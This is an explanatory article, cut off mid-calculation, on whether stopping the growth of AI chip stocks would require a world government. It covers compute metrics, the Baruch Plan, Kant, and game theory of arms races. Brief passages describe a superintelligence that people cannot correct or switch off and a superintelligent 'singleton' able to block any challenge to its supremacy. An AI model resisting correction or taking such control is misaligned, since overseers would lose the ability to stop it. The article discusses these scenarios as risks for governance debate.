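# Would halting the growth of AI hardware require a world government, and could the attempt cause international conflict?

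## AI hardware and what it would mean to stop acquiring it

AI hardware is the computing equipment that companies, governments and universities use to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Its core component is the AI chip, a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models require. Some researchers and campaigners, joined in September 2026 by heads of AI companies, argue that AI is advancing too fast and should slow down. One way to slow it is to stop or limit the build-up of chips. Critics commonly object that this would need a world government, because no country can impose such a rule on all the others. They add that an attempt to create a world government, or to act like one, could end in war.

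Whether the objection holds depends partly on what would stop. A chip factory in Taiwan and a rented server in Texas are both AI hardware, and a rule about one may not affect the other.

### Chips, compute and data centres

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor handles many kinds of task, largely in sequence. These operations make up nearly all of a modern AI model's computation. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known AI chip, and Google and Amazon design their own. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, six times as much as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research institute, gives an estimate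 that AI chips were about one in every 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so a rule aimed at them would not have to affect phones or cars.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. "Compute" means the processing power that a developer has or uses. Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak speed on simple 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on specifications, and real performance can differ from them. Anyone drafting a limit would have to consider that two countries with equal totals on paper could have unequal capacity.

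A single chip is of little use for building a leading model. Engineers mount dozens of chips close together in cabinets called racks, then fill whole buildings with connected racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips. The connections between chips must also be fast. During training, groups of chips work on different portions of the data and exchange their results before the next step begins, so a slow connection delays them all.

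The largest such site by compute in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By its count, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Training, running, and why more compute has meant more capable AI

To train a model, chips process vast amounts of text, images or practice problems and gradually adjust the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, means using it to answer a question or carry out a task.

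Training Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. Epoch AI calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the same work. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, each performing about two thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, would need roughly a month at its rated speed, and longer in practice.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one, and anyone who has the model's file can copy it. But serving the whole public takes a lot of hardware. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half to run models for around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The same chips can do both jobs, so a data centre that answers customers' questions this month can train a new model the next. Counting an owner's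 chips therefore shows what the owner could do with them, but not how they are being used.

More compute has tended to produce more capable AI because it lets developers train larger models on more data, and such models make fewer errors. It also lets researchers run more experiments to find better methods, and it lets a finished model work longer on a hard problem. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, the compute used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The link between compute and ability is loose, however, because better algorithms also raise ability, and a newer model often outperforms an older one that took more compute to train.

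Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter was still rising about 2.5-fold a year.

### Four different things to stop

People who talk about "stopping AI hardware" may mean that factories should stop making AI chips, that buyers should stop acquiring them, that the total stock should be capped, or that owners should not use their chips for certain work.

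OpenAI is the intended user of Stargate UAE, but the chips will probably belong to G42, an Emirati AI company. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, last revised in November 2026, listed no working compute at the site. It projected about 253,000 H100-equivalents in the first two buildings by December 2026 and about 2 million by January 2028. The later figure is uncertain because the Emirates are rethinking their 5-gigawatt data centre project, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This example assumes that a restraint takes effect when the first two buildings are full and the others are empty.

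| Restraint | What the site's operators could still do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop chip production | Run their 253,000 H100-equivalents for any purpose; fill the empty buildings with chips that already exist | Obtain any chip made after the cut-off |
| Stop purchases | Run what they have for any purpose | Take delivery of more chips, even though factories go on making them |
| Cap the stock at its present level | Replace old chips with new ones of equal total compute | Pass 253,000 H100-equivalents by any route |
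| Limit use | Expand to 2 million H100-equivalents and serve customers | Train a model above an agreed number of FLOP, or do other prohibited work |

If chip production stopped, the number of chips in use would keep growing for a while, because chips take months to get from the factory to a working rack. Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were in operation. The remaining 4 to 8 million would have filled the empty Abu Dhabi buildings at least twice.

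A ban on purchases alone would not stop companies from acquiring AI hardware. Google designs its own chips for its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use. Barring OpenAI from buying chips would not affect the Abu Dhabi site, where G42 would be the buyer. The ban would also have to cover rental, manufacture for a company's own use, and orders already placed. However, the Abu Dhabi site depends on American export permission, reportedly for 100,000 advanced chips a year, so the US government could end its growth without the agreement of any world body.

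The effect of a cap depends heavily on the unit it uses. According to Epoch AI, the speed of leading chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year. If the cap counted chips, an owner who replaced them all after three years could have about four times the compute and still comply. A cap in H100-equivalents would prevent this, but that unit is imprecise.

Of the four restraints, only the limit on use would restrict what existing chips do. The other three would still allow the 253,000 H100-equivalents in the first two buildings to perform all the arithmetic behind Grok 4, which would take about twelve days at their rated speed. But a limit on use is much harder to enforce, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what they are computing.

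Some advocates want several of these measures at once. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, outlines ending the production of AI chips, monitoring existing chips so that they run only low-capability AI, and legally restricting research into better algorithms. This goes well beyond a hardware halt, which is an enforced stop to adding AI chips to a country's or the world's stock. A halt caps the stock at today's level, and bans on production or purchase are ways to achieve it.

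### A halt and a slowdown

A hardware slowdown is an enforced limit on how fast the stock may grow. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year from the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025, it would reach about 125 million in two years. A slowdown that allowed growth of 25 per cent a year would permit about 31 million by then, and a halt would keep the stock at 20 million.

A slowdown is easier on the industry than a halt, but it is harder to negotiate because someone has to choose the rate and divide each year's permitted additions among countries that all want more. A halt avoids that bargaining but leaves the United States with most of the large sites, and governments that are behind will object. Chips wear out after some years, so a halt also needs a rule on whether owners may replace them, since the stock shrinks if they can't.

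AI would continue to improve under either kind of halt. Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. They could also take a larger share of the existing supply. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest served purposes such as choosing what people see in social media feeds. Even under a perfectly enforced halt, a rich developer could therefore multiply its compute several times over by outbidding other users. A halt would remove one source of growth in AI capability, probably the largest physical one, and its full effect would take some years to show.

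### Why some people want a halt and others oppose one

The most serious argument for a halt is that people could lose control of AI. Developers might build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, before anyone knows how to make it pursue the aims they intend. People might then be unable to correct it or switch it off. *If Anyone Builds It* argues for preventing such a system for decades. It concludes that AI research and development must stop almost entirely, since nobody knows how much capability is too much. It adds that delay makes the task harder, because better algorithms will let fewer chips do dangerous things.

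Other supporters of restraint worry more about how people will use AI, for example in cyberattacks or weapons, and tend to favour milder measures. In a 2024 report that the University of Cambridge summarised in *Artificial intelligence*, nineteen researchers explored a global registry of AI chips, built-in limits on how many chips can connect to one another, and a "start switch" that several parties would have to turn on before a risky training run. They focused on hardware because chips are physical and come from a handful of suppliers, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

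Another argument for pausing hardware growth is that it would give safety research a chance to catch up with AI, provided that researchers used the time well. This argument appeals to people who are unsure how large the danger is. More chips speed up AI more than they speed up safety research, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges present techniques for examining the inner workings of advanced models inadequate for reliable verification.

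Opponents of a halt expect AI to speed up medicine, science and ordinary work, and argue that delay would harm people who might have benefited. A halt would also be indiscriminate, since much of the world's AI compute serves biology, robotics or commerce rather than the race to build the most capable models. Investment in chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so the economic shock would be large. Many opponents also doubt the danger, because they think that present methods will not lead to superintelligence or that trouble would appear gradually enough for engineers to fix it. They therefore see a halt as accepting a certain loss for a speculative gain. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a supporter of the Cambridge report, also warns that badly designed controls on compute could invade privacy and concentrate power.

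The remaining objection is that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by halting, even if the advocates of a halt are right about the danger. Governments increasingly regard advanced AI as a matter of national security. Two states with large AI industries might each prefer that both stop rather than that both race. But if one stops alone, it gives up the economic and military benefits and still faces whatever danger the other's systems create. A government that sincerely wants general restraint therefore has reason to keep acquiring chips until it trusts its rival to stop, and those acquisitions look to the rival like proof that it never wanted restraint.

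How hard it is to get rival governments to stop acquiring AI hardware depends on their preferences, which outsiders cannot observe. Good evidence of what the other side is doing may be enough for a government that would rather see both sides stop than win the race. But one that would rather win will comply only under a penalty it cannot escape. People ask for an authority above states because they might face such a government.

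## World government and the weaker kinds of international authority

An authority could stop a reluctant government from acquiring AI chips without governing the world. States already limit one another's weapons and technology in several ways, some of which require them to give up very little power. Five arrangements cover most of the range from weakest to strongest.

In a deal between two great powers, each side carries out its own commitments and checks that the other does the same. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, and each monitored the other with its own satellites. In a coalition that controls supply, states that make something few others can make decide together who may buy it. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, coordinate their exports of nuclear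 equipment. The group takes little power from its members but imposes rules on buyers who had no part in writing them.

A treaty regime is a set of rules that states accept by consent, usually with inspections and a right to withdraw. Most draft AI treaties take this form. A supranational authority is a body that states have given the power to make binding decisions in a limited field, while they keep their sovereignty elsewhere. A world government is a single authority above all states that can force them to obey and that they cannot lawfully leave.

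Four tests help to tell these arrangements apart.

| Arrangement | Can a state refuse to join? | Can it leave? | Can it veto decisions? | Who holds the force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal between two great powers | Yes | Yes, usually after notice | Yes, either side can | Each side |
| Coalition that controls supply | Suppliers can; buyers have no say | Suppliers can; buyers must find another source | Suppliers usually can; buyers cannot | The suppliers, mainly by withholding goods |
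| Treaty regime with inspectors | Yes | Yes, usually after notice | It can reject new duties, but often not a finding that it broke the rules | Member states |
| Supranational authority | Yes | Usually | Not in the fields it has transferred | Member states |
| World government | No | No | No | The government itself |

Of these arrangements, only a world government has its own army or police force. Under the others, member states have to penalise a violator themselves, at their own cost and risk.

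### The IAEA, the Security Council and the European Union

Real institutions do not fit these categories neatly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to have nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament, and all its other members promise never to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate body founded in 1957, checks that they keep this promise. Its inspectors measure stocks of uranium and plutonium and install cameras and seals. A state can refuse to join the treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, or leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

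No state can veto a finding by the IAEA's board that it has broken its obligations. But the agency cannot force its way into a building. It reports the breach to the UN Security Council, where governments decide what to do. The inspectors' powers can therefore vary greatly depending on who supports them. Iraq was in no position to refuse inspectors after losing the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council sent the IAEA to find and dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and made Iraq's acceptance a condition of the ceasefire.

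On paper, the Security Council is the closest existing body to a world government. Under the UN Charter it can order sanctions or authorise military action, its decisions bind every member state, and there is no procedure for leaving the UN. But a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, the same five that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto it. The Council also has no army. The Charter's drafters expected states to sign agreements to provide it with troops, but none did, so it relies on states that volunteer forces, such as the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

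The tests give different results for different states. The UN Security Council can give Kenya an order that Kenya can neither veto nor lawfully ignore. The United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, can veto any order aimed at them. Even a weak state may defy the Council if other states will not fight to enforce its decisions. North Korea, for example, kept its nuclear weapons after the Council ordered it to abandon them in 2006.

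The European Union is the clearest example of a supranational authority. Its law overrides national law in fields such as trade and competition. Most of its laws need the approval of the European Parliament and of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. A government may therefore have to obey a law it voted against, although taxation and foreign policy still require unanimity. Countries join voluntarily and can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

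The European Union has no troops to compel a member state, but it can withhold money. In 2021 its highest court fined Poland a million euros a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission, the Union's executive, deducted the fines from Poland's EU funds. An authority that allocated AI chips would have similar leverage over states that could not make their own.

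### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments negotiated over an international authority that would have owned the dangerous parts of atomic technology. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and many scientists who had worked on them feared an arms race. The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to propose controls. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the most detailed American plan, which became the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Zaidi and Dafoe recount this history in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of its lessons for governing AI.

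The consultants did not think inspection would be enough, because peaceful and military nuclear programmes use much of the same material and equipment, and an inspector would often have to guess what a government intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the UN, that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and carry out every activity with a military use. Any such plant run by anyone else would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, no country would be far ahead.

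According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this plan relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, kept international control of dangerous activities but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also took a harder line on violations. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he called for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. He told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

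Baruch's reason was that a country that seized a plant could build a bomb within twelve months, he estimated, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. The Authority's plants were therefore dangerous as well as reassuring, because a government could use the ones on its soil to gain a lead in building bombs. The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

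By the four tests, Baruch's Authority would have been a supranational body with unusually severe penalties. States could have refused to join. The fourteen measures in his speech included no right to leave, and no violator could have vetoed its own punishment. But the Authority would have had no army, so the other states would have had to fight a war to punish a great power.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, while two UN committees under the Security Council would handle scientific exchange and compliance. Zaidi and Dafoe say the plan left penalties to each country's own law. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko rejected that interpretation at the time and told a committee in July that the Security Council could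 also impose sanctions.

The Soviet government objected to the American timetable, which required it to reveal its uranium deposits and nuclear plants early while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, made the same criticism, pointing out that secrecy about its resources and progress was almost all the Soviet Union had to bargain with. Disclosure could also have helped American bombers find their targets.

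Gromyko also objected to the loss of the veto. In a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he argued that removing it would violate the Charter and treat the great powers as likely cheats from the start. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to keep the veto, since American allies dominated the UN and could outvote it. Gromyko's broadest complaint was about sovereignty. According to a press report in Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he warned that an authority with unlimited control of atomic energy would interfere without limit in a nation's internal affairs.

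Even so, the Soviet Union was willing to accept some international control. Gromyko agreed that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the plan got no further.

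### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One obstacle was a dilemma common in arms control. The Soviet Union would have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its survival, while inspections that Stalin could accept would have left too much hidden.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union seems to have wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. Gromyko was judging in hindsight, but his view fits what Stalin was doing at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American administration was negotiating only for propaganda.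 American leaders had less interest in a bargain because they overestimated their lead. Many officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and one war plan assumed that it would probably continue until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The veto may have mattered less than the argument over it suggested. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original report, thought Baruch was wrong to insist on the point. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the Council's voting rules.

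Some writers on AI conclude that the plan asked states to give up too much. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, contrasts the plan's failure with the success of the SALT agreements. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology.

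History only partly supports this view. Gromyko's proposal would have taken much less power from states than Baruch's, but it failed in the same months because the United States would not disarm based on a promise alone. SALT and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded, but they also required less of the leading powers, since they let the United States and the Soviet Union keep large arsenals. A halt on AI hardware would require the leading states to stop their own build-up, which makes it harder to achieve than a treaty that mainly restrains others.

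Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the episode. A proposal that would normally look naive became official American policy because the technology was frightening and a terrible war had made people doubt ordinary politics. But they warn that one case proves little and that AI differs from atomic energy in important ways. Private companies build AI, and it already has great economic value, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes of the 1940s and their commercial value was unclear. Also, once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little advantage. AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops mattering so much, so a leading state would have less reason to think it had enough.

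### The older debate about a world state

The idea of a single world authority is much older than the atomic bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes how Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that a universal monarch should settle disputes between kings. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that individuals should submit to a ruler to escape violence, but he did not think states needed to do the same. He reasoned that states protect their people's work and trade, so life among rival states is less miserable than life among individuals without a ruler.

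Nuclear weapons weakened that argument. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that these weapons leave states as exposed to one another as individuals are in Hobbes's state of nature, and Alexander Wendt built on this in claiming that a world state is inevitable. Deudney disagrees, and now favours a system in which states restrain one another without a ruler above them.

Immanuel Kant made the best-known objection to a world state in 1795. He feared that a single power ruling all nations would become a "soulless despotism" and destroy freedom. He also thought that laws lose their effect as a government's territory grows, so the despotism would eventually collapse into anarchy. His ideal was still a world republic of free and equal citizens. He did not think it achievable in his time, so he recommended a federation of free states that would protect each member's independence without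 acquiring the powers of a state.

By the four tests, Kant's federation is closer to a treaty regime than to a government. His objection therefore applies most strongly to an authority with its own army and the power to make law on any subject, and much less to an agency that counts chips and reports violations. Some modern scholars doubt that even a full world government would lead to tyranny. Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, argues that world government is more plausible and desirable than most people think.

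### Bostrom's singleton

The world could also act as one without a government in the usual sense. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic and a global dictatorship would both qualify.

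A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton if no one could challenge it. It might enforce a few basic rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Bostrom also includes a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favor one another, which gives everyone else a reason to adopt it. All of these singletons could solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

A halt on AI hardware is a coordination problem, but that does not mean that only a singleton could solve it. Two rivals can keep an agreement as long as both prefer it to a race, even though either could break it. Under a singleton, neither could break the agreement, and this power to bind everyone is the main attraction of a singleton as well as its main danger. Bostrom observes that when one state fails, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may intervene, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. None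 of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton, and advanced surveillance might make it permanent.

Bostrom also thinks a singleton could emerge from a technological race if one state or group gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others from catching up. A world authority could therefore arise even if states refuse to create one.

### What people mean by "world government"

Scholars use the term "world government" in both strict and loose senses. The legal scholar Richard Falk, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia, says a world government must at minimum settle all disputes between states by law, disarm them completely, pass and enforce global legislation, and have some central leadership. A halt on AI hardware would not require anything so extensive, since states could keep their armies and make their own laws on every other subject.

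Bostrom uses the term loosely when he describes the League of Nations and the UN as attempts at "limited forms of world government". According to a reading list by the World Government Research Network, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2013 that a world government already exists, in a form much like that of the early United States.

In arguments about AI, "world government" often means any international control that binds a state against its will. A halt might well need a world government in that loose sense, but the European Union would also count as one, and Britain was able to leave it. The inescapable despotism that Kant feared would require a world government in a stricter sense, with its own armed force and no way for states to leave. A critic who uses the loose sense to show that a halt needs a world government cannot then use the strict sense to show that the result would be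 tyranny. The objection that a halt requires tyranny succeeds only if nothing weaker than a strict world government could restrain a great power that wanted to keep acquiring chips.

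## The argument that only a world government could enforce a halt

The claim that nothing weaker than a world government could stop a determined great power from acquiring AI chips rests on five premises.

1. Each state gains by acquiring chips while the others abstain.
2. States will therefore break a promise to abstain unless someone enforces it.
3. Only a power above states can enforce promises between them.
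4. One large holdout can defeat a halt, so that power must cover every state.
5. A halt must last a long time and grow stricter, so that power must be permanent and intrusive.

If all five are true, a halt needs a world government in the strict sense. No state could refuse to join, because a holdout would defeat the halt, and no state could leave, because the halt has to last. A state also could not veto a decision against itself, because then nothing would stop it from cheating. The world government's laws might cover only chips, but if it had enough force to overrule the United States and China on chips, it could probably overrule them on other matters too.

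Removing any premise greatly weakens the conclusion. If holdouts did not matter much, an alliance of the main chip-producing states might be enough. If the halt could be short, states could set up an emergency authority and dissolve it afterwards. If states would keep their promises without enforcement, or could themselves punish cheating, they would need no authority above them.

### Who has made the argument

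Much of the argument appeared in a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum debate about pausing AI. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause would mean, whether it was possible, and whether it would help. There was some agreement that in a successful pause governments would ban the most advanced models, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Such a ban would restrict how chips were used, so their owners could keep buying more.

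In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose opposes a pause on two separate grounds, one of which is that governments will not agree to it. Belrose writes that "each individual country stands to reap enormous economic and military benefits" if it refuses to sign, or signs and carries on in secret. Belrose also argues that a pause would create new rivals, because governments outside it would see a chance to overtake the leaders. Belrose expects something closer to the race for the atomic bomb than to the ban on chemical weapons, because advanced AI would be far more useful than poison gas.

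Belrose also argues that a successful pause would itself be dangerous, because enforcing the ban would take a global government, and creating one would make a lasting worldwide tyranny much more likely. Belrose gives several reasons to expect states to cheat, but none for thinking that only a global government could stop them.

Belrose also points out that most pause proposals of the time exempted research into better chips, because chips have so many ordinary uses. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten years. Developers could then train much larger models as soon as a pause ended, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to correct its faults. A hardware halt with a cap in H100-equivalents would answer only part of this objection. If chip research continued, the jump would only be delayed until the halt ended and owners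 could buy the improved chips.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the argument more carefully, and about dangerous technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, so they have so far relied on the urn containing no black one.

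He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems that involve vital national security, and people and governments have widely varying motives, many selfish and a few destructive. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

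Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, fits a race between states. His example is a world in which nuclear submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed. Two governments that both wanted peace might still attack out of fear of each other. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could work the same way. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

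Bostrom thinks it plausible that "absent effective global governance, states would in fact fail to solve this problem". His main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and scrapping the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but after decades of effort they had only partly disarmed. Effective global governance would make the solution simple, because an authority could ban the dangerous technology and send inspectors, or keep some of it as protection against anyone who broke the ban. He also doubts that states could wait for a clear threat before building such an authority, because negotiations can take decades and a new technology might leave much less time.

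Bostrom's argument supports less than people sometimes take from it. He treats the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says little about the disadvantages of global governance and gives no verdict on whether the world should have more of it. He uses "global governance" to cover not only a world government but also strong multilateral institutions, or a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency. Any of these would need to handle only the most dangerous coordination problems. He mentions one success under existing arrangements, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

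If Bostrom is right, states need some reliable way to restrain one another. He leaves open whether that must be a government.

### Early proposals to restrict chip-making

The idea of controlling AI through its hardware is older than the current AI boom. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern Branwen wrote largely around 2012, explores how governments could slow the steady improvement of computer chips. Gwern mentions an informal 2009 proposal by Anthony Berglas, who later decided that nobody could restrict hardware effectively.

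Gwern's concern was brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, which some people regarded as a threat to humanity. Emulation would need enormous computing power, while AI designed from scratch might need much less if programmers found efficient enough methods. Slower progress in chips would therefore make it more likely that designed AI came first. Developers have since built today's leading AI systems from scratch and needed vast amounts of hardware to do it, which weakens this reasoning. Gwern asked only whether slowing chip progress was feasible and did not argue that it was desirable, noting that slower economic growth causes deaths.

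Gwern's analysis of chip factories is still relevant. At the time, fewer than fourteen companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty could make an older generation of chips, but only five could make the newest. The factories were also easily disrupted. In December 2010, a Toshiba memory plant took two days to recover from a voltage drop of about 0.07 seconds, which cut world output of that type of memory by 7.5 per cent for the quarter. Gwern thought a factory would be hard to keep secret because of its size and its use of power and water.

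Gwern gives a "singleton world government like the UN Security Council" as an example of an organisation that might do the regulating. The Council is a poor example because its permanent members have vetoes. But Gwern concludes that one nation or a coalition could regulate without a world government. At the time, all the leading factories seemed to be in the United States or allied countries.

Gwern expected this advantage to disappear if China built its own advanced factories, which the designer of one Chinese processor thought possible by about 2031. Gwern considered it very unlikely that China would join a plan to restrict such factories, because its government depended on economic growth for support, saw international rules as biased against it, and felt entitled to develop as the West had. A coalition that controls the chip supply can therefore enforce a halt without a world government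 only while no large state outside it can make enough chips.

### A race between two states

The first three premises are about what states want and how they can influence one another. A simple game can test the logic of these premises. Two states each decide whether to halt or race, and the numbers show how much each outcome is worth to them.

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State halts** | 3 each | State gets 0, rival gets 4 |
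| **State races** | State gets 4, rival gets 0 | 1 each |

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to race or halt. If its rival halts, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to halt makes no difference because it does not change the payoffs. Tax havens are a smaller example of the same problem. Governments could collect more if they all taxed capital at a similar rate, but a country that taxes capital less attracts money from the others, and havens have survived repeated international attempts to close them.

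An enforcer would solve the problem by imposing a penalty of more than 1 on any state that races. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a lone racer would get 2.5, less than the 3 it could get by halting. Other states could impose such a penalty without a world government by refusing to sell the racer something it needs, if it had no other supplier.

### If a catastrophe would hit the winner too

The game so far assumes that a state racing alone will win. It might instead build an AI that nobody can control, and suffer the resulting catastrophe along with everyone else. If this danger lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, a state whose rival halts does better by halting too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. Once both have halted, neither gains by resuming the race, so in this game the agreement holds without an enforcer.

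Racing is also stable, however, because a state that halts while its rival races still gets 0 instead of 1. Each state's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the chance that the rival halts, halting is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Halting is better when *p* is more than one half. Two governments in this position mainly need evidence of what the other will do, and inspectors with no power to punish might provide it.

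How likely a catastrophe must be to produce this change depends on how bad the government considers it. If catastrophe is as bad for the racer as being left behind, with a payoff of 0, racing alone becomes worse than halting when the chance of catastrophe is above 25 per cent. If the government considers catastrophe much worse than losing the race and gives it a payoff of −10, a chance of just over 7 per cent is enough.

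Governments act on how dangerous they believe AI is, which may differ from how dangerous it is. Belrose doubts that anyone could persuade every government that AI is as hard to control as pessimists think. One sceptical government is enough to spoil the agreement, because a government that sees little danger will race whatever its rival does. A rival that knows this will race too, even if it is frightened, unless it thinks a race between the two would be worse than being left behind.

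### If the game repeats

States also deal with each other more than once, so a state that cheats today may suffer for it later. Suppose that neither state fears a catastrophe and a lone racer gets 4 again. The states now play the game repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.9). Each state halts until it catches the other racing, and then races forever.

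Halting for ever is worth 3 + (3 × 0.9) + (3 × 0.9²) and so on, which adds up to 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 30. Racing for ever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. A state that cheats for one period gains 1, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If its rival catches it, it faces a future worth 10 instead of 30. This loss of 20 starts one period later, so it counts as 0.9 × 20, or 18, today. If *d* is the chance of detection in each period, cheating does not pay when

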